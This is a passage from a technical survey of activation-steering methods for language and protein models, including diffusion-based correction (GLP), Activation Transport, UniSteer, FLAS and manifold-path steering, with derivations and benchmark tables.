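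$$p_\alpha(z) \;\propto\; p(z)\, e^{\alpha M(z)}.$$

Here $M(z)$ is the average log-probability of the token in contexts with the trait, minus its average in contexts without it.

Suppose we steer towards positive sentiment, and the next word is "wonderful" with probability 1 per cent, "good" with probability 9 per cent and something neutral otherwise. Let $M$ be 2 for "wonderful", 1.5 for "good" and 0 for the rest. At $\alpha = 2$, "good" rises to 56 per cent and "wonderful" to 17 per cent, as we wanted. At $\alpha = 10$, "good" falls to 6 per cent and "wonderful" rises to 94 per cent. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that most tokens rise and then fall like this, while the probability collects on the few tokens with the highest $M$. Experiments on eleven language models supported their predictions.

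Very strong steering has a similar effect in a transformer like Llama, which rescales the residual stream to a standard length before each layer uses it. As $\alpha$ grows, $\alpha v$ becomes much larger than the original activation and everything the later layers add. After the final rescaling, only the direction of $v$ remains, so the host gives the same next-token probabilities for every prompt.

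The other explanation is that the later layers learned to process only real activations, and a strongly steered one is unlike any of them. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) attributes repetition and high perplexity to steered activations that drift from the natural distribution in length or direction. *Why Steering Works* (2026) builds a similar idea into a mathematical model, which assumes that the host's capability decays as steering pushes activations off the manifold. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) provides some direct evidence. On questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, steering along a curve fitted to real activations gave outputs closer to the host's natural ones than steering in a straight line did.

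If the only problem is that steering overshoots, a smaller $\alpha$ would work as well as any correction. If the activation itself is the problem, correcting it with GLP could give more fluent text at the same strength of trait.

### The correction, line by line

The correction takes a real activation $h$, a steering vector $v$ and a strength $\alpha$, and works as follows.

1. Add the vector: $h' = h + \alpha v$.
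2. Standardise $h'$ as in GLP's training, which gives $x$.
3. Add fresh noise: $z = (1-t_0)\,x + t_0\,\epsilon$. Luo and colleagues use $t_0 = 0.5$, as they did in the host-loss test.
4. Denoise: follow GLP's predicted velocity from $t_0$ back to 0, as in sampling. The setting is 20 steps, although the published pseudocode spaces 20 time points from 0.5 to 0 and so makes 19 updates.
5. Restore the scale by undoing the standardisation, and return the result to the host.

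GLP receives no information about the trait or the original activation, and it treats the noised vector as it would a real activation with the same amount of noise.

Correcting one activation for every token that Llama 8B generates makes generation take about nine times as much computation as usual. The GLP for this model has 3.4 billion parameters, so the 19 runs for each correction take about eight times as much computation as the host needs to process one token.

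The method comes from image editing. *SDEdit* (Meng, He and colleagues, 2021) started from a crude painting, such as a few coloured strokes in the layout of a bedroom. It added enough noise to hide the brush marks but not the layout, then used a diffusion model to remove the noise and fill in realistic detail. More noise made the picture more realistic but less faithful to the painting. Starting times, which set the amount of noise, worked well between 0.3 and 0.6 for reasonable paintings. These values don't carry over directly to GLP, because the two methods mix in noise on different schedules.

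Meng and colleagues also point out that an all-white image is so far from any photograph that it needs a large amount of noise to become realistic, which makes the result less faithful to the original. Very strong steering may have the same problem.

The analogy is also weaker because a single vector $v$ produces both the trait and the damage in steering. In a painting, noise destroys the fine detail that needs repair before it destroys the broad layout worth keeping. Whether noise can separate the damage from the trait depends on how real activations vary.

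### How much of the edit survives

We can calculate the effect exactly when real activations follow a simple distribution. Take one coordinate and suppose that, after standardisation, it has a standard normal distribution. The noised value $z_t$ then has variance

$$\sigma_t^2 = (1-t)^2 + t^2,$$

and the best prediction of the velocity is

$$u^*(z,t) = \frac{2t-1}{\sigma_t^2}\, z.$$

The fraction in front of $z$ is the derivative of $\log \sigma_t$, so $z_t$ grows or shrinks in proportion to $\sigma_t$ along the path. Since $\sigma_0 = 1$, following the path from $t$ back to 0 divides the noised value by $\sigma_t$. An edited value $x$ therefore ends up at

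$$\frac{1-t}{\sqrt{(1-t)^2+t^2}}\;x \;+\; \frac{t}{\sqrt{(1-t)^2+t^2}}\;\epsilon.$$

The first fraction is the share of the edit that survives. The table applies this fraction to an edit that shifts the coordinate by 4 standard deviations. The last column shows the average result for a sampler like SDEdit's, which adds fresh noise at every step and keeps $(1-t)^2/\sigma_t^2$ of the edit.

| Starting time $t$ | Share kept by GLP's path | A shift of 4 becomes | With fresh noise at every step |
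|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.92 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.39 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.05 |

At $t = 0.5$, the correction is equivalent to reducing $\alpha$ by 29 per cent and adding some noise. A weaker edit would have avoided any damage that it repairs. Text from a corrected activation would probably still be more fluent than text from an uncorrected one at the same $\alpha$, because the edit is smaller. We therefore have to compare their fluency at equal trait strength, or their trait strength at equal fluency.

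Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, and this is where the correction begins to do something useful. In a principal direction with standard deviation $s$, the share that survives at $t = 0.5$ is

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+1}}.$$

In the earlier Gaussian example, a tenth of the directions have variance 9.1 and the rest have variance 0.1. The correction keeps 95 per cent of an edit in the high-variance directions but only 30 per cent in the low-variance ones, where real activations hardly vary. It reduces a shift of 4 in a low-variance direction from nearly 13 standard deviations from the mean to fewer than 4. This is an improvement if the low-variance components of the edit cause the damage and the high-variance ones carry the trait. But in this example, a single matrix multiplication plus noise would do the same job as GLP, and it would need only a covariance matrix.

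When activations form clusters, a learned model is more useful, but the result of the correction is harder to predict. In the earlier example with two clusters, the centres lie at $-0.98$ and $0.98$ after standardisation. Suppose steering moves an activation from the left-hand centre to 0.3, in the gap. Mixing in noise at $t = 0.5$ gives $0.15 + 0.5\epsilon$, which is positive with probability 62 per cent. If it is positive, the path leads into the right-hand cluster and the correction completes the edit. Otherwise, the activation returns to the left-hand cluster and most of the edit is lost.

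### Three experiments on Llama

Luo and colleagues tested the correction on three kinds of steering vector. They usually measured steering strength as $r$, the length of the added vector divided by the length of an average activation. In each experiment they varied the strength and had a language model judge how strongly the outputs showed the target trait and how fluent they were. They plotted one score against the other, with and without correction. A method is better if its curve lies further out, because it produces more of the trait at the same fluency.

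The first experiment used 500 randomly chosen directions from an SAE for Llama 8B. For each direction, the host model continued five general instructions at ten strengths from $r = 0.2$ to 2, writing up to 128 tokens. The judge compared the output with a published description of the direction and gave 0 to 2 points each for concept and fluency. With the correction, the output scored higher on concept at the same level of fluency. Luo and colleagues conclude that SAE steering fails partly because the edited activations are unrealistic, not only because the description doesn't match what the direction does.

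The outputs were still poor at the strengths chosen for the paper's examples, where fluency was 0.56 without correction and 0.65 with it. In one example, the instruction was to solve a cubic equation, and the SAE entry stood for proper nouns and significant dates. The uncorrected output was a long list of multiple-choice options. The corrected output was an invented history of the equation with dates, which expressed the concept much better but didn't solve the equation either. The judge's two scores don't measure whether an output follows the instruction.

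The second experiment used persona vectors, which are difference-in-means vectors for character traits, to steer the instruction-tuned version of Llama 8B towards evil, sycophancy and hallucination. For each trait, the host generated ten answers to each of 20 questions at each of 14 steering strengths, and the judge scored trait and fluency from 0 to 100. The correction gave higher trait scores at the same fluency for all three traits. The GLP had been trained only on activations from the base model, so a GLP can remain useful after its host is trained further.

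The third experiment tested whether better GLPs improve steering more. Luo and colleagues steered Llama 1B with a difference-in-means vector for positive sentiment as it continued 100 neutral openings from web text for 20 tokens each. They averaged the concept and fluency scores over strengths from $r = 1$ to 2. The average rose with the compute used to train the GLP, and so did each score separately.

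They also ran a larger check on Llama 8B, with 1,000 openings and no language model as judge. A sentiment classifier scored the trait, and they measured fluency by the likelihood of the continuation under the same host model. The correction again moved the curve of trait against fluency outwards, for both positive and negative sentiment.

Luo and colleagues give examples of sentiment steering on their project page. In one, the opening text says that the government announced plans. The uncorrected output continues with building "a new 1,000,000,000", followed by more zeros, while the corrected output continues with a new railway line 1,000 kilometres long. The corrected output is much better English, but it isn't obviously more positive.

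Luo and colleagues found the correction most helpful at $r \ge 1$. At $r = 1$, adding a steering vector at right angles to the activation turns the activation by 45 degrees and makes it 41 per cent longer. The correction helps less when a weaker edit produces enough of the trait.

In Luo and colleagues' results, GLP improves the trade-off between trait strength and fluency, but fluency still falls as the trait gets stronger. At the strengths used for the persona examples, for instance, fluency is only 34 out of 100. In a summary for general readers, they nonetheless write that GLP can help to steer a model "without the usual tradeoff in writing quality".

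### Repair or weakening?

The settings used for these examples show that the correction weakens edits somewhat. To reach the same fluency, the evil persona needed a strength of 2 without correction and 3 with it, and positive sentiment needed $r = 1.2$ without correction and 1.6 with it, so the corrected edits used strengths 1.5 and 1.33 times as high. The ratio would be 1.41 if the correction only weakened an edit, as in the standard normal calculation.

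Weakening the edit can't explain the whole result, however, because Luo and colleagues compared whole curves, and a method that only reduced $\alpha$ would move outputs along the uncorrected curve, not beyond it. In the third experiment, all the GLPs used the same noise level, which largely determines how much they weaken an edit, yet the better-trained ones gave better results. This also suggests that weakening isn't the only cause, but it isn't conclusive, because a poorly trained GLP adds errors of its own.

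It remains unclear whether the repair requires a diffusion model. Luo and colleagues compare the correction only with uncorrected steering, which leaves out several cheaper alternatives:

- A fitted Gaussian would show how much of the gain comes from means and covariances alone.
- Rescaling the edited activation to its original length costs almost nothing. *A Coin Flip Per Token* reports consistent fluency gains from simple guards against drift, with the same steering vector and strength.
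- Noise without denoising would test another possibility. The correction draws fresh noise at each position, and this may help to break the loops in which steered text repeats itself.
- Prompting needs no access to activations. Macocco and colleagues found that it brought concepts into the text better than steering did, as did fine-tuning, though both were worse at removing toxicity.

The scores seem reasonably trustworthy. Macocco and colleagues compared a language model's ratings of about 1,200 outputs with human ratings. Agreement, measured by kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect), was 0.78 for the presence of a concept and 0.62 for fluency. They used a different judge model from Luo and colleagues, but a similar 0-to-2 scale.

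They also warn that likelihood is an unreliable measure of fluency, because repetitive text is easy to predict. In the larger sentiment check, this would tend to inflate the fluency scores of uncorrected outputs that repeat themselves, so repetition probably doesn't explain the correction's advantage there.

### Steering proteins

Hinjos and Urcelay tested the correction on the smaller of their two protein hosts. They steered three properties up and down: hydrophobicity (how strongly a protein repels water), electric charge, and an instability index. Each steering vector was the average activation of proteins in the top quarter for a property minus the average for the bottom quarter.

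ESM-2 fills in hidden amino acids using those on both sides, rather than writing a sequence from left to right. In each round, Hinjos and Urcelay hid a random 10 per cent of a protein's amino acids, added the steering vector at those positions and had ESM-2 predict replacements. They did this for 30 rounds, enough to rewrite about 96 per cent of the positions at least once. In the corrected runs, GLP processed every steered activation before ESM-2 predicted the replacements, with $t_0 = 0.7$.

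The uncorrected runs were a stronger baseline than the one in the Llama experiments, because Hinjos and Urcelay rescaled each steered activation to its original length. Steering therefore changed only the activation's direction, by about 14 degrees at a strength of 0.257 and 33 degrees at 0.642.

To measure the effect, they steered 40 low-scoring proteins up and 40 high-scoring ones down, then subtracted the second group's average change from the first's. The table gives this difference in units of the property's standard deviation across natural proteins.

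| Property | Uncorrected, 0.257 | Corrected, 0.257 | Uncorrected, 0.642 | Corrected, 0.642 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrophobicity | 0.2 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 7.4 |
| Charge | 0.9 | 3.6 | 7.2 | 9.3 |
| Instability | 0.3 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 4.1 |

The correction made steering much more effective, especially at the lower strength. This is surprising, since only 39 per cent of an edit remains at $t = 0.7$ in the standard normal calculation. One possible explanation is that, as in the example with two clusters, a small push towards hydrophobic proteins is enough for GLP to complete the move, adjusting other entries of the activation to match. Hinjos and Urcelay don't test this explanation.

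They also ran the whole procedure at zero steering strength and found that the correction itself introduces a bias. Without the correction, rewriting moved both high- and low-hydrophobicity proteins towards the average. With it, hydrophobicity rose in both groups, by about 1.8 standard deviations more than without correction. The corrected proteins gained leucine and valine, two water-repelling amino acids, and the same happened in the runs for the other two properties. Moving activations towards typical ones therefore also moves the output towards particular content. The table reports the difference between the results for the two steering directions, which removes any bias that is the same in both.

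A correction for text could have a similar bias, perhaps towards the subjects and style of ordinary web pages. Luo and colleagues list no steering strength of zero for their experiments, so their results don't show how the correction alone changes the trait scores.

Hinjos and Urcelay then used GLP's diffusion loss to check whether the correction makes activations typical again. For hydrophobicity, the loss was 0.87 on unsteered activations and 1.74 at the greatest steering strength. One pass of correction reduced it to 0.94, removing over 90 per cent of the increase. However, the same GLP made the correction and measured the loss, so a separate model or a trained classifier would be a more independent check.

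This improvement didn't last. When Hinjos and Urcelay fed the finished proteins back into the host and recorded new activations, those from corrected runs were no more typical than those from uncorrected ones. The host outputs only an amino acid at each position and computes the next activations from the resulting sequence, so a realistic activation in the middle of the network doesn't guarantee a realistic sequence.

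The proteins also became less likely to fold properly. ESMFold, a program that predicts protein structure, gives a confidence score between 0 and 1. Average scores for the six groups of starting proteins ranged from 0.37 to 0.65. After 30 rounds of rewriting without steering or correction, they ranged from 0.23 to 0.32. Adding steering or correction made little further difference, so the rewriting itself caused the drop. Confidence stayed close to its original level when the host had rewritten no more than about 15 per cent of a protein.

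A different search method made at most 50 single replacements and tried to keep the sequence probable. Without steering or correction, it preserved more of the structure than the usual procedure (0.41 compared with 0.29). But steering had only about an eighth as much effect on hydrophobicity with this method.

A second set of experiments fixed one SAE entry at a high value to produce a structural motif. The correction consistently helped only with helices, which depend mainly on neighbouring amino acids. Even without steering, it raised the helix fraction from 0.54 to 0.77, another sign that the correction has its own bias. Complete zinc fingers never appeared. They need specific amino acids at distant positions to come together, and GLP cannot coordinate these because it corrects each position separately.

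### Should the protein result carry over to text?

The language model uses each corrected activation to choose a token, then reads that token as input like any other. Steering can affect the layers below the edit only through this text. If steering has produced an odd sentence, the activations at the next position will reflect it, even if the corrected activations were typical.

There are two reasons to expect a better outcome for text. First, a language model normally writes each token once and keeps it, whereas the protein procedure repeatedly rewrites a finished sequence. Second, corrected activations keep affecting generation, because the layers above the edit can attend to earlier positions. In the protein procedure, each round starts again from the sequence alone.

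The Llama experiments also provide some direct evidence. The larger sentiment check measured fluency by running the host on the finished continuation and computing its likelihood, which is close to the step at which the protein result no longer held. The corrected continuations did better on this measure at equal trait strength, so some of the improvement survived the conversion to text. But the continuations were short, and a likely text need not produce typical activations. To repeat the protein test exactly, we would run the unsteered host on finished texts of matched trait strength and compare the diffusion loss at each position. The texts would need to be long enough for errors to build up.

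The protein study appears to be the only published test of GLP's correction on a host outside the Llama family, so apparently no one has replicated the result on another text model. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) plots concept against fluency as Luo and colleagues do, but tests a different remedy. Its host has built-in sparse layers that can discard unusual components of a steered activation. As steering grew stronger, fluency fell more slowly than in an ordinary transformer. The highest concept score was about 0.23, compared with 0.18 for the ordinary transformer.

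*Manifold-Guided Attention Steering* (2026) uses a simpler correction. It fits a low-dimensional subspace to activations from runs in which the host answered correctly, then projects an activation onto that subspace only if it has drifted past a threshold. It did better than three existing methods across mathematics, programming and molecule design, on three families of models. Its target distribution is narrower than GLP's because it covers only activations behind correct answers, and the method is meant to prevent errors rather than add a trait.

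The threshold would be easy to add to GLP, which alters every activation it receives, including ordinary ones. The threshold would help most with gentle or occasional edits, since nearly every strongly steered activation would cross it. For strongly steered activations, Luo and colleagues suggest giving GLP the clean activation as an extra input, so that less information is lost to the noise.

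## Steering: generating or transporting activations towards a chosen behaviour

GLP corrects an activation after a steering vector has pushed it somewhere unusual. Another approach is to learn where activations associated with the desired behaviour lie and move the activation there directly.

### Distributions, conditions and maps

A model of $p(h)$ describes all the host's activations, so it can't be used on its own to steer towards a particular behaviour. With a conditional model, $p(h \mid c)$, we could replace the current activation with a sample that fits a condition such as "be polite". But steering has to change the behaviour while preserving the other information in the activation, and the sample would probably belong to an answer to a different question.

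A transport map $T$ turns each activation $h$ into a new one, $h' = T(h)$. It matches the target if $T(h)$ follows the target distribution whenever $h$ follows the source distribution. Many maps do this, and some are useless for steering. For example, a map from rude to polite text could send activations from rude chemistry answers to those of polite cooking answers, and activations from rude cooking answers to those of polite chemistry answers. The new activations would match the distribution for polite text, but every answer would be about the wrong subject. Optimal transport makes such swaps less likely by choosing, among the maps that match the target, the one that moves activations the least on average.

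### Activation Transport

For a single number $a$, the optimal map preserves order, so the smallest source value goes to the smallest target value, and so on:

$$T(a) = F_{\text{target}}^{-1}\big(F_{\text{source}}(a)\big),$$

where $F(a)$ is the fraction of values below $a$. The flow for the two-cluster example used the same construction. Estimating an optimal map for thousands of numbers jointly would take far more data. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, therefore treat each neuron separately and restrict its map to a straight line. They call the method Activation Transport.

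To fit it, they run the host on a few hundred sentences with the behaviour and as many without, and average each neuron's value over each sentence. They sort the source values $a_{(i)}$ and the target values $b_{(i)}$, pair them by rank, and fit a line by least squares:

$$T(a) = \omega a + \beta, \qquad \omega = \frac{\sum_i (a_{(i)} - \bar a)(b_{(i)} - \bar b)}{\sum_i (a_{(i)} - \bar a)^2}, \qquad \beta = \bar b - \omega \bar a.$$

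Suppose a neuron has the values 1, 2 and 3 on source sentences and 4, 6 and 8 on target sentences. The means are 2 and 6, so $\omega = (2 + 0 + 2)/2 = 2$ and $\beta = 6 - 4 = 2$. The map sends 1, 2 and 3 to 4, 6 and 8. A difference-in-means vector adds 4 to each source value and gives 5, 6 and 7, which have the right mean but half the spread.

The strength $\lambda$ interpolates between no change and the full map:

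$$a' = (1-\lambda)\,a + \lambda\,T(a), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

Rodríguez and colleagues fit the maps one layer at a time, applying each layer's maps before recording activations from the next, because changing one layer alters the input to later layers. When removing a behaviour, they leave a neuron's value unchanged if it falls outside the range seen in the source sentences, where the fitted line is least reliable.

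Activation Transport treats each neuron separately, so it ignores how neurons vary together. If two neurons are uncorrelated in the source and strongly correlated in the target, but each has the same mean and spread in both, the method leaves their activations unchanged. A linear map also can't split one cluster into two. Rodríguez and colleagues found that most neurons' activation distributions have a single peak. However, the joint distribution of several such neurons can still have multiple clusters.

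The table below compares the linear map with a mean shift, which uses the same procedure but fixes $\omega$ at 1, and with inference-time intervention (ITI), which adds a vector found by a linear classifier. The first two rows give the percentage of continuations that were toxic, for 1,000 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text. The last two give accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

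| Test and host | Unsteered | ITI | Mean shift | Linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, Gemma-2-2B (lower is better) | 4.17 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Toxicity, Llama-3-8B (lower is better) | 5.80 | 1.60 | 1.38 | 1.35 |
| TruthfulQA, Gemma-2-2B | 21.1 | 24.5 | 25.1 | 26.0 |
| TruthfulQA, Llama-3-8B | 25.5 | 30.1 | 32.9 | 33.2 |

The linear map does about as well as the mean shift, apart from a 0.9-point lead on one test. Matching each neuron's spread as well as its mean adds little here, but it makes the strength easier to set. Rodríguez and colleagues steered Gemma-2-2B towards seven concepts, such as football and clouds. The linear map worked best at about $\lambda = 1$, where a language model judged that 87 per cent of outputs contained the concept. The mean shift needed a strength of about 2.5 and ITI about 5.

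Activation Transport did less well in a later reproduction, *Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026). The paper tested it on AxBench, a benchmark of concepts described in words, which gives each output a combined score from 0 to 2 for concept, instruction-following and fluency. On the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B, Activation Transport scored 0.14 when applied at one layer and 0.19 at all layers, compared with 0.18 for a difference in means and 0.73 for prompting. However, Jin and colleagues had only 72 examples of each kind per concept and edited the outputs of whole transformer blocks, whereas Rodríguez and colleagues generally got their best results at normalisation layers.

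### Flows conditioned on a description

Activation Transport needs a new set of maps for every behaviour, whereas *UniSteer* trains one conditional model, $p(h \mid c)$, for many. It uses flow matching, as GLP does, but its network also receives a description of the behaviour, which a small frozen language model encodes as vectors.

The training data is about 270,000 examples from existing datasets on personas, helpfulness, harmlessness, specific concepts and formatting rules. Each example pairs the host's activations on a response with a description such as "Be evil." GLP is instead trained on unlabelled web text, and only the steering vector it corrects requires examples of the behaviour.

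To steer, UniSteer starts from the host's current activation and uses two descriptions, one for the current behaviour and one for the wanted behaviour. In GLP's time convention, with noise at $t=1$, let $F_c^{s \to t}$ mean following the learned velocity for description $c$ from time $s$ to time $t$. The edit is then

$$h' = F_{\text{wanted}}^{\lambda \to 0}\Big(F_{\text{current}}^{0 \to \lambda}(h)\Big).$$

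This procedure, called partial inversion, moves the activation part of the way towards noise under one description and back under the other. Unlike GLP's correction, it adds no random noise. If the two descriptions are the same, the activation returns to where it started, apart from errors from taking finite steps.

A simple case shows how far the edit moves an activation. Suppose one coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 under both descriptions, but its mean is $m_1$ under the current one and $m_2$ under the wanted one. With a perfect model,

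$$h' = h + \left(1 - \frac{1-\lambda}{\sqrt{(1-\lambda)^2 + \lambda^2}}\right)(m_2 - m_1).$$

This is just a difference-in-means vector with a particular strength. The edit covers 29 per cent of the distance between the means at $\lambda = 0.5$, UniSteer's setting for personas and truthfulness, and less than 1 per cent at $\lambda = 0.1$, its setting for formatting rules. With full inversion ($\lambda = 1$), a perfect one-dimensional model gives exactly the optimal transport map, whatever the shapes of the two distributions. A learned conditional distribution can therefore improve on a fixed vector only where the two distributions differ in more than their means.

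UniSteer compensates for small edits with classifier-free guidance, a technique from image generation that exaggerates the effect of the description. During training, the network sometimes receives no description, so it also learns an unconditional velocity $u_\varnothing$. In the usual form of guidance, steering then follows

$$u = u_\varnothing + w\,(u_c - u_\varnothing).$$

At $w = 1$ this is the ordinary conditional velocity. UniSteer searches for the best $w$ separately for each host and test, between 5 and 30 for most tests and between 50 and 70 for AxBench. At these values, the flow no longer leads to the learned distribution $p(h \mid c)$ and may overshoot it, much as a strong steering vector would. Realistic training data therefore doesn't guarantee realistic edits, and the edited activations would need their own classifier two-sample test to check whether they are realistic.

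The next table compares UniSteer with a difference-in-means vector and LoReFT, a low-rank edit trained separately for each behaviour. All three host models are instruction-tuned. Persona and TruthfulQA scores range from 0 to 100, and AxBench scores from 0 to 2.

| Host and test | Unsteered | Difference in means | LoReFT | UniSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, persona | 19.4 | 67.3 | 20.8 | 72.0 |
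| Llama-3.2-1B, TruthfulQA | 64.0 | 65.3 | 70.1 | 68.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, AxBench | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, persona | 4.1 | 28.0 | 54.7 | 77.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, TruthfulQA | 54.4 | 56.7 | 73.9 | 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, AxBench | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, persona | 5.1 | 80.7 | 42.8 | 81.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA | 85.9 | 81.5 | 84.0 | 90.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AxBench | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.60 | 0.68 |

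UniSteer beats the fixed vector in every row, by a wide margin on AxBench but by only 1 point on personas in the largest host model. The persona score averages only outputs that a judge rated above 40 out of 100 for coherence, so it doesn't show how many outputs each method made incoherent. UniSteer's training data came partly from the same collections as all the tests except TruthfulQA, but the baselines used the same data.

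Because the condition is text, a user can combine several requests in one description, such as "be concise, harmless and end with this phrase". Adding several steering vectors can fail because they interfere with one another. On prompts with up to ten formatting rules, UniSteer raised the share of responses that obeyed every checkable rule from 5.6 to 6.8 per cent on Llama-3.2-1B and from 10.4 to 13.1 per cent on Qwen2.5-7B. With up to five rules, UniSteer made no difference on Qwen2.5-7B. The prompts already stated the rules, so these figures measure what steering adds to prompting.

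### Using the conditional model as a classifier

UniSteer can also label an activation. For each candidate label, such as "toxic" and "non-toxic", it partly inverts the activation and reconstructs it under the same label:

$$E(c) = \left\lVert h - F_c^{\lambda \to 0}\big(F_c^{0 \to \lambda}(h)\big)\right\rVert^2.$$

It then chooses the label with the smallest error. On ToxiGen, a set of toxic and harmless statements about social groups, its AUROC was 0.88, 0.90 and 0.92 on the three hosts, compared with 0.89, 0.87 and 0.86 for LoReFT.

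These results are good, but the score is hard to justify in theory. With infinitely small steps, following a flow forwards and then backwards under one label would return every activation exactly to its starting point, so $E(c)$ would be zero for every label. The score therefore consists entirely of errors from taking finite steps. These errors may well be larger when the label doesn't fit, perhaps because the velocity then changes more sharply along the path, but a more accurate solver would shrink the signal. Comparing the diffusion loss under each label would avoid this problem. *UniSteer* also doesn't compare its classifier with a logistic-regression probe.

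### A learned velocity without a learned distribution

Flow-based activation steering (FLAS), the method that Jin and colleagues propose, also uses a velocity that depends on a text description, but it doesn't model the distribution of activations. It starts from the host's current activation, $h_0$, and takes $N$ steps:

$$h_{k+1} = h_k + \frac{T}{N}\, v\!\left(h_k, \tfrac{kT}{N}, c\right).$$

The result, $h_N$, goes back into the host. The total time $T$ sets the strength. If the velocity were constant, the method would be equivalent to an ordinary steering vector. Jin and colleagues train $v$ on the host's next-token loss for example answers that show the concept, and they need no examples without it. A second loss term keeps the velocities for different concepts from pointing in the same direction, but no term measures whether $h_N$ resembles a real activation.

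On 100 AxBench concepts absent from training, FLAS scored 1.02 on the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B, compared with 0.76 for prompting and 0.61 for HyperSteer, an earlier method that generates a steering vector from a description. On Gemma-2-9B, FLAS scored 1.11 and prompting 1.09. This 0.02 lead is smaller than the sampling error of about 0.04 that Jin and colleagues measured on the 2B model, so the two methods are about equal on the 9B model.

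FLAS needs a lot of training data to reach these scores. Jin and colleagues trained it on about 16,000 concepts, and it began to outscore prompting only somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500. Once trained, it needs only a description to steer towards a new concept. Generation takes 1.4 to 1.5 times as long as usual, a much smaller increase than the ninefold rise in computation from GLP's correction on Llama 8B.

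The learned edits differ considerably from a fixed vector. Paths for different concepts start in a shared direction, then bend towards separate regions. Edits also vary in direction across token positions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.29, where a fixed vector would give 1. Using a single step lowered the score on Gemma-2-2B from 1.02 to 0.84, still above prompting. Most of the advantage over a fixed vector therefore seems to come from adapting the edit to the concept and the activation, and a smaller part from following a curved path.

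FLAS shows that effective steering doesn't require a model of $p(h)$ or $p(h \mid c)$. But because it is trained only on the output text, it could learn to use hidden pathways like those Grant and colleagues describe. A conditional activation model may be less prone to this, although guidance as strong as UniSteer's may remove that advantage.

### Paths along fitted curves

Some concepts, such as days or ages, have a natural order, and researchers can fit a curve through their activations and steer along it. Suppose the average activations for the seven days of the week lie evenly around a circle. Monday and Thursday are then 154 degrees apart, and the midpoint of the straight line between them is only $\cos 77^\circ = 0.22$ of a radius from the centre. That point is almost equally close to all seven days, so it represents none of them well.

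*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* tests this on Llama-3.1-8B with questions about days, months, letters and ages. The method groups layer-28 activations by their correct answer, averages each group, and fits a smooth curve $s$ through the averages in order. If $h_0 = s(u_0)$ and $h_1 = s(u_1)$ are two points on the curve, the two kinds of path are

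$$\text{straight: } (1-r)\,h_0 + r\,h_1, \qquad \text{curved: } s\big((1-r)\,u_0 + r\,u_1\big), \qquad 0 \le r \le 1.$$

Steering along the curve moved probability from one day to the next in order, while steering along straight paths made it jump between non-adjacent days. The researchers measured how natural the outputs were by calculating their distance from a second curve, fitted to the host's unsteered output probabilities. On weekdays, the curved path scored 0.34 and the straight one 0.93 (lower is more natural), and the ratio was similar on the other three tasks.

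Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, found a similar effect with a continuous quantity. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of random numbers from a normal distribution, and the model learned to predict numbers with the same mean and spread. Steering the activations in a straight line from a mean of 300 towards 700 made the predicted distribution much too wide by the time its mean reached 500. Steering along a fitted curve kept the standard deviation close to the original 100.

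However, a smooth curve through examples doesn't show that the host uses the points between them. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, examined the weekday circle in Llama-3.1-8B and two other hosts. When they steered Llama around the circle at layer 2, the output hardly changed near each day and then jumped to the next day, a pattern much like the stable regions Janiak and colleagues found. The output changed smoothly only when they steered at layer 28, close to the output.

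Gupta and colleagues also looked for text that would produce activations between those for different days of the week. One candidate was time of day, but moving an activation halfway from one day to the next changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large change in another direction shifted it by one to two hours. Text expressing uncertainty between two days mostly moved activations inwards from one of the days, not around the circle. In about 33,000 excerpts from web pages, the activations formed seven clusters once the researchers had removed the effect of the preceding text.

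The curve therefore crosses gaps in the distribution. A spline through seven averages can't represent these gaps, but a good model of $p(h)$ would assign them a low density. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* describes a version that penalises movement more where density is low, but its experiments use splines. The result for weekdays may not apply to quantities that vary continuously, such as the means in Sarfati and colleagues' experiment.

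### Learning the surface instead of the curve

Fitting a spline requires an answer label for every prompt and the correct order of the answers. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, avoid both by learning a measure of distance from the host's outputs. They train an encoder $\varphi$ so that two activations get distant codes when they lead to different probabilities over a fixed list of answers. Steering then follows the path $\gamma$ between two activations that keeps

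$$L(\gamma) = \int_0^1 \left\lVert J_\varphi(\gamma(r))\, \gamma'(r) \right\rVert dr$$

as small as possible, where $J_\varphi$ is the encoder's matrix of derivatives. A small extra penalty discourages movement that leaves the code unchanged. Training takes about 1,000 prompts per task and the list of possible answers, but no labels for individual prompts.

Oozeer and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the same four tasks. The first three result columns measure distance from natural outputs, so lower is better. The last two give the probability of the intended answer at the end of the path. This probability is the same for the straight line and the spline because they share endpoints.

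| Task (number of answers) | Straight line | Spline | Learned path | Final probability, line or spline | Final probability, learned path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays (7) | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.009 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Months (12) | 0.112 | 0.115 | 0.046 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Letters (22) | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.035 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Ages (91) | 0.188 | 0.208 | 0.531 | 0.14 | 0.79 |

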